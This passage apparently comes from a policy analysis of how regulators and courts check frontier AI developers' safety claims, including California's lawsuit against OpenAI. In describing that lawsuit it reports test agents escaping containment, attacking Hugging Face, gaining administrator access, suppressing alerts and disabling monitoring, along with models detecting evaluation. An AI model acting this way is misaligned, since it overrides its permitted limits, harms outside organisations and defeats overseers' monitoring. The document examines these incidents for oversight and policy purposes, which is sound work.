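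The Commission can ask a developer for its technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer then has to provide access, which can include source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The Commission can require the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's availability on the EU market, or require the developer to withdraw or recall it.

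Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with a turnover above €500 million, the limit is 3 per cent, or about 11 days' revenue. A developer can also incur these fines for ignoring a request, giving misleading information or refusing access, so it can't avoid a fine by withholding evidence of whether its model was safe.

In late August the Commission began sending requests for information to developers. A request doesn't imply wrongdoing, and the Commission has to protect confidential answers, so customers can't infer much when a company receives one. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the rules, which limits what the Commission can demand of older products.

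If a developer signed the Code of Practice, the Commission's checks focus on whether it kept its commitments. Other developers have to demonstrate compliance in another way, and the Commission warned in 2025 that they could expect more requests for information and access. Meta refused to sign that year, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories can still be evaluated and fined, but the Commission can take their commitments into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

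The Commission can search a company's offices without warning in competition cases, but its powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act cover documents, information and access to the model. To use these powers, an official has to know roughly what to ask for. In June 2026, for example, a Commission official would have had little reason to ask OpenAI about agents' message boards.

California's officials can demand less. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design and disclose their risk management while government bodies verify their claims. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the researchers behind the report, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to CalMatters. The report explains that California chose this approach because acting too early may lock in ineffective rules, while waiting too long may expose society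 to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later.

SB 53 itself gives regulators little power to verify what developers report. The Office of Emergency Services has to review incident reports, but the law doesn't give it a right to test a model or read the logs behind a report. The attorney general can subpoena documents in an investigation and demand evidence in a lawsuit, but investigations and lawsuits are slower than inspections and usually start after something has gone wrong.

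The November report proposes a much stronger power. UA.News reports that officials could order an immediate halt to a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of humans losing control. The order would apply while a court reviewed it, and the developer could ask the court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

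An emergency office needs evidence within hours to use a shutdown power well. A report that arrives two days after an attack would often be too late, and acting on a rumour could shut down a service that hospitals rely on. This is another reason to give regulators continuous access, or to rely on auditors who already have it.

### Federal rules and international promises

The United States has no federal law of this kind. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. OpenAI said in a November announcement that it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, ITPro reported. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced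 in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", so officials can't use it to demand an auditor's report or penalise a company that never commissions one.

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes its terms. The bill uses the same threshold as California, 10^26 operations, though officials could adjust it. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents to the Commerce Department. State attorneys general could choose to receive those reports too. The largest developers would also have to hire verification organisations licensed by the department.

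The bill grew out of a more specific discussion draft from June. Auditors would have checked large developers every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The audit duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

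In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labour unions, consumer advocates and a Democratic commission in the House quickly rejected it. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal ones. This trade might give regulators better evidence for three years, but it would also remove the state laws that Congress could learn from. The federal audits might also lapse just as auditors were getting good at them.

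The FRONTIER Act has not come to a vote. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only less strict state laws and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

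The current Congress ends in early January, so supporters will probably have to introduce the bill again. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but their 56 senators are four short of the 60 that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 67 to override him.

Foreign governments have mostly made promises. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, reproduced in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The 22 signatories at the launch represented 20 countries and the European Commission.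 By October nearly 30 countries supported the statement, according to the Finnish foreign ministry.

The statement creates no duties. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, were absent from its launch, as were Britain and France. Canada's ambassador to the UN, David Lametti, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries could combine their economic influence with California's to persuade the largest companies. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thought it would be very hard to create an international system before the United States had a domestic one.

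Britain and France signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November, along with seven other governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral but not Google, Meta or xAI. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits the developers to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could keep that promise without changing anything it does now. The commitment to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use, is more useful because an evaluator could ask for a demonstration.

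### What the regulator actually receives

The table compares the laws and proposals by the evidence that would reach an official who wanted to check a developer's claim.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | What the developer must provide | Evidence the developer did not write |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 | Technical documentation and answers on request; reports of serious incidents | Evaluations by the Commission or experts it appoints |
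| California, SB 53 | In force | Published frameworks and model reports; summaries of internal risk assessments; incident reports within 15 days | Reports from employees and the public |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Published frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | Whatever an investigation finds |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Nothing that an official can enforce | An external auditor's findings, if the company shares them |
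| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee; rewrite under way | Published frameworks; incident reports | Assessments by licensed verification organisations |
| California's November proposals | Recommendations only | Incident reports within 48 hours; figures on computing used to automate AI research | Verification organisations' unredacted findings |

Of these regulators, only the European Commission can already insist on testing a model itself, but this power alone is a poor basis for ranking the regimes. A Californian official who receives a frank summary of an internal risk assessment may learn more than a European official who tests a released model and finds nothing, especially if the model detected that it was being tested. The EU's powers are more valuable when a developer is evasive, because officials can check its account against other evidence.

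The laws also leave the claims of smaller developers largely unchecked. A company with $400 million in revenue could train a model above California's computing threshold without having to publish a safety framework or summarise its risk assessments. It would still have to report critical incidents and publish basic information about its models. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify that a company falls under them. Computing power is harder to verify than revenue because the developer holds the records of its own training runs.

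### Private auditors or government inspectors

Under California's proposals and the FRONTIER Act, the government licenses private organisations to do most of the checking. A government could also employ the inspectors itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations its own staff at every commercial nuclear power plant.

Hadfield has argued for the private model for years. In *Regulatory Markets*, she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators could compete to find better methods, and they could change a test in weeks, while a legislature might need years.

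The most practical reason to use outside evaluators is expertise. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues warn that a proper evaluation needs specialists in areas such as privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety, and that auditors should also examine the incentives inside the company. A state emergency office is unlikely to employ all of these people, and it would have to compete with AI companies to hire them. But a government can build this expertise. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a public body, broke the safeguards of GPT-5.5 in six hours.

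Critics of private auditing mainly worry that auditors will be loyal to the companies they audit. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, CalMatters reported. METR takes no money from AI companies, so the pressure comes from its need for access.

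Government approval of an auditor doesn't guarantee a careful inspection. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with unauthorised industrial silicone until 2010, even though TÜV Rheinland, a government-approved German certifier, had assessed its quality system. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or test the implants unless they had evidence that something was wrong. An AI law that required an audit without specifying what the auditor must examine could have the same result.

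Legal requirements can also make audits shallower. O'Shaughnessy argues that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to comply, and that assessors then find it harder to get support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, argues nearly the opposite, that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from staging tests merely to reassure the public. Both can be right if the effect depends on what the law requires. Companies will probably do the minimum if they only have to commission an audit, but they have less room to stage a test if they must also give the auditor specified logs and interviews.

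Government inspection also has drawbacks. An official investigation found in 2010 that some inspectors at the US Minerals Management Service, which supervised offshore oil drilling, had accepted gifts such as sports tickets from the companies they inspected. Politicians can cut an agency's budget or replace its director. A government that buys AI for its armed forces may not want an unfavourable report on its supplier. Companies may fear that security agencies will use the software weaknesses an inspector finds instead of having them fixed. An American developer might particularly object to giving a foreign government its source code.

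The state can remove much of the conflict of interest by assigning the auditors, an option California's report suggests considering. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors gives this idea some support. The Commission can already do part of this by appointing independent experts to evaluate a model. When it does, private inspection differs little from public inspection, because the regulator chooses the inspector and receives the findings regardless of who employs her.

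A body that licenses private auditors must be able to tell a good audit from a bad one. For that it needs some of the same scarce experts whose absence was the reason for using private auditors, though fewer of them. If a thorough audit costs $5 million, a regulator could have two repeated in full each year for $10 million, and auditors who didn't know which two would be repeated would have a reason to do all of them well. Without repeats, the regulator would have to judge audits from the auditors' own reports.

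A state-assigned auditor supported by a small public team therefore seems a better starting point than either approach alone. The auditor should have access to the company's live monitoring. The agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, so an annual audit or a report 48 hours after discovery would have come too late to stop it. An inspector outside the company would have depended on someone at OpenAI to alert her.

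## Holding a developer to its claims after an incident

Inspectors are most useful before something goes wrong. Afterwards, officials and injured people can also go to court and use a developer's blog posts, system cards and safety framework as evidence. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, relying heavily on what the company had published about its own safety.

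### How a safety claim becomes evidence

Courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception for the defendant's own words. If OpenAI published a sentence about its monitoring, the state can use that sentence as evidence without finding the employee who wrote it.

After an incident, a developer's earlier statements can damage it in two ways. A reassuring statement that was wrong may have deceived people, while a warning helps to prove that the company knew about the danger. California Attorney General Rob Bonta uses OpenAI's statements for both purposes in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He alleges that the company's assurances about its safeguards were misleading. He also argues that the attack was foreseeable, noting that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

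To prove deception, a plaintiff compares the company's statements with its conduct when people read them. Suppose a developer's website says that a person reviews every security alert from its test environments, but the logs show 400 alerts in May that nobody opened. The statement was false in May, whatever the company believed when writing it. If the website had said only that the developer takes security seriously, the same logs would prove much less, because American courts treat vague boasts as "puffery" that no sensible customer relies on.

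California has already tried to hold a company to its claims after an incident. In May 2026 it sued the genetic testing company 23andMe over a 2023 data breach that exposed nearly 7 million people's information. The state alleged that the company had publicly boasted about its commitment to security while ignoring numerous warnings that somebody had got into its systems (Bloomberg Government, *California Sues 23andMe Over 2023 Breach of Millions’ Data*, 2026).

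### The legal routes

Consumer-protection law is the most direct way to challenge a false safety claim. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The attorney general has to prove only that the company's statements were likely to mislead the public, not that anybody lost money or that the company meant to deceive.

Negligence is harder to prove, because the plaintiff must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused harm. Hugging Face could probably show harm, but a hospital that only fears a similar attack could not. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a private suit in which a woman alleged that ChatGPT had worsened the delusions of a man who was stalking her. She combined negligence with claims for defective design, failure to warn and unfair competition.

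A company's safety framework can help show what care it thought necessary. A company that breaks its own rule isn't automatically negligent, but a jury may ask why it had the rule. Following industry practice isn't a complete defence. In 1932 an American appeal court held a tug owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug owners supplied them. An AI developer could therefore be negligent even if its monitoring was as good as its rivals'.

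A public nuisance is something that harms or threatens a whole community, such as a factory that fouls a town's air. A state can sue over one without proving that anybody made a false statement, though published claims can still matter. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a nuisance verdict against paint companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its opioid marketing, refusing to extend nuisance law to the sale of a lawful product. OpenAI's case is arguably closer to the factory example, because the attack came from the company's own tests rather than a customer's use of its product.

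Plaintiffs often use several of these routes at once. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts: four for deceptive and unfair practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, one for fraudulent misrepresentation and one for public nuisance. If the judge rejects the argument that ChatGPT is legally a product, the counts other than product liability may survive.

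### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, and OpenAI Group, its business arm, for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state pleads its facts "on information and belief", which means it believes them but doesn't claim to know them first-hand. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

The table compares the main assurances the state calls misleading with the conduct it alleges. The last column gives OpenAI's public statements, as quoted or described by the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* and by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring.

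| Assurance, as the state describes it | Conduct the state alleges | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental tests ran under strict control and constant oversight | OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing outsiders' resources | Its monitors of the models' reasoning did not run on these tests |
| Test environments were strong enough to contain the models | Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face; agents also gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems | The attack was a "warning shot", and it is making test environments more isolated |
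| Appropriate safeguards applied throughout development | OpenAI removed protections for tests, broke its own internal policies and carried on despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate | It is strengthening its safeguards and spending more on them |

The first comparison looks the most damaging because OpenAI has admitted a gap in its oversight. It also matters whether staff missed the signs or saw them and continued anyway. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI could reply that the activity looked minor at the time.

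The allegation that OpenAI removed safeguards is weaker by itself, since independent evaluators also ask for models without them. The state has a better argument if it shows that OpenAI removed them without making the test environment secure enough to compensate.

According to California, OpenAI admitted to Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta then called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They could range from an agent opening a forbidden web page to one stealing passwords. Comparing OpenAI with its rivals would also require knowing how many tests each company ran and how hard it looked for escapes.

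OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that California disagrees, pointing to an agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. The state lists foreign health databases among the targets that OpenAI and others identified only after the July attack. If so, the portal's owners had no warning for weeks because nobody had recognised what the agent had done. A reporting deadline that starts on discovery can't prevent such a delay, but a court can ask whether the company should have discovered the incident sooner.

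Neither claim is based on SB 53, and the complaint's caption doesn't cite it. The state could still use SB 53, because breaking another law can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But SB 53 doesn't fit the facts well, partly because its narrow definition of catastrophic risk limits its ban on misleading statements. Not For Private Gain also reports that the framework OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 mostly covers models released outside the company, whereas the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can rely on any public statement that was likely to mislead, including one about ordinary security.

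Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the state wants damages, but the complaint's title lists different remedies. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California judges counted each misleading communication as a violation, and in 2022 an appeal court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson.

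An injunction could affect OpenAI more than the penalties. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state wants the court to order OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments. A judge could punish OpenAI for disobeying the order, so keeping its promises about monitoring would no longer be voluntary.

### OpenAI's reply

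Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He also said the company had worked extensively and transparently to understand the problem since the attack, including by publishing a technical report and notifying affected organisations.

Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations during tests, so Pusateri is right that the problem isn't confined to OpenAI. This could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable for the industry, but it could also help the state, because a danger that every laboratory has identified is hard to call unforeseeable. The timing matters, since many of the similar incidents came to light only after the attack on Hugging Face.

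The two sides also disagree about how far OpenAI has cooperated. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena. The state complains that it received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can give frequent briefings and still withhold internal documents.

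### Promises that officials can enforce

OpenAI had also made promises directly to Bonta's office. In October 2025 the company finished restructuring its business arm as a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public mission as well as shareholders. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained in return for allowing the restructuring. On questions of safety and security, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a release. Within a year, at least one director besides the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, must serve on the nonprofit's board but not the company's.

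In September 2026 Not For Private Gain assessed how well OpenAI was keeping these commitments. It gave the company some credit because Kolter had testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested two model delays and met no resistance. But the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help the committee's part-time members oversee the company. Ten months after the restructuring, OpenAI hadn't yet named the second independent director. It had appointed two new directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

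The group opposed the restructuring, so it had reason to look for failures. It acknowledges that much of the relevant information isn't public. Its finding about the missing director is easy to check, but it is much harder to check whether directors considered only the mission, since that depends on their reasoning. The group also notes that OpenAI hasn't publicly defined what counts as a "safety and security" decision.

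These promises still differ from those in a safety framework, because specific officials obtained them and can act if OpenAI breaks them. Members of the public mostly have to persuade those officials to act. According to the Economic Security Project, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition has asked Bonta to evaluate whether OpenAI is keeping its commitments. His November suit names the foundation as a defendant, but neither of its claims is for breach of the restructuring agreement.

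The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can also make a company's promises enforceable. An official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Myrow describes the investigation as a response to the Hugging Face attack, although Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, but the agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually negotiates an order and seeks penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to an order about users' privacy in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle allegations that it had broken that order. If the agency did the same with AI laboratories, a claim about monitoring could become a duty that lasts for years.

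### Whether liability makes candour costly

Bonta also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that he cites the company's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The count of 80 incidents also came from OpenAI, and a rival that never searched its logs would have had no such number to give him.

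A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to publish less and to choose vaguer words. OpenAI's two frameworks show what this could look like. According to Not For Private Gain, the Preparedness Framework provides for working with outside parties on evaluations and tests of safeguards. In the later framework, which exposes OpenAI to penalties under SB 53, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". A developer that wanted to reduce its legal risk would write something similar, but this doesn't prove that fear of penalties caused the change, and OpenAI says that the older framework remains the foundation.

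Disclosing a danger before an incident can protect a company against a claim of deception. If OpenAI had announced in June that its monitors were not running on some cybersecurity tests, the state would have found it hard to argue that the public believed otherwise. Disclosure is no defence to nuisance, however, and it can strengthen a negligence case against the company by proving that it knew about the danger. Staying silent is also risky, because a company that hid what it knew will look worse if its internal messages come out in court.

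Requiring every large developer to publish the same figures would remove some of the advantage of saying little, because the most candid developer would no longer be the easiest to sue. The law would have to specify those figures closely, such as the share of a developer's agent runs that had live monitoring last quarter or how long it took to discover each escape. A developer required only to describe its approach to monitoring could answer vaguely. Outsiders would still have to check the figures.

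Lawmakers could also protect companies that report problems in good faith. American aviation has had such a system since the 1970s. Pilots and other staff send confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. A similar rule could encourage AI developers to report near misses, although keeping the reports anonymous would be hard when only a few companies run tests of this kind.

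The protection should cover the report, not the underlying facts. If a developer reports an escape, the state could agree not to use the report itself as evidence, while victims could still demand the logs and sue. Otherwise a company could avoid responsibility for an attack by reporting it quickly. California already has a narrower rule, under which a plaintiff can't use a company's later safety improvements to prove that it was negligent. OpenAI can therefore strengthen its test environments without Bonta being able to use the changes as proof of negligence. The rule doesn't generally protect a public explanation of why the old environments failed.

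### What courts can compel, and why it comes late

During discovery in a lawsuit, each side can demand evidence from the other. The state could ask for internal messages, drafts of safety claims and the records of each of the 80 incidents, and could question employees under oath. OpenAI's embedded evaluators can't read its staff's Slack messages, but a court can order the company to hand over the relevant ones. OpenAI couldn't normally use a confidentiality agreement to stop a former employee from testifying. Lawyers could also seek records from other companies, including Hugging Face.

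Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery might produce a fuller account of what happened. This has already worked in Musk's lawsuit, where Kolter's testimony revealed the two delays. But courts have weaknesses as investigators. Companies can usually withhold confidential conversations with their lawyers, and partly for this reason, many ask lawyers to direct investigations after a security breach. Judges can seal trade secrets, so the public may never see them. Lawyers look for evidence that supports or defeats a legal claim, which may not be what an engineer needs to prevent the next attack.

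Discovery also starts late. Bonta sued four months after the attack, which is fast for a state, but OpenAI can first ask the judge to dismiss the case, and the two sides will probably argue over which documents it must produce. The California lead paint case began in 2000 and settled in 2019. Even a case a tenth as long would outlast several generations of models.

The evidence can disappear in the meantime. Not For Private Gain reports that when OpenAI rebuilt a server that the agents had crashed in early July, it accidentally wiped the agents' message board. According to Myrow, 15 other states have demanded that the company preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. Preserved logs would be useful in court years later, but they can't replace running the model itself.

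A developer that expects a lawsuit may also put less in writing and limit evaluators' access, because a plaintiff might be able to demand the evaluators' notes. A confidentiality clause can't fully protect those notes, because it doesn't usually override a court order.

If OpenAI and California settle before discovery is complete, much of the evidence may stay private. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, could make publication a condition of any settlement. When American states settled with the big tobacco companies in 1998, they required the companies to put millions of pages of internal documents online. Researchers still use those documents to study what the companies knew about the dangers of smoking while denying them.
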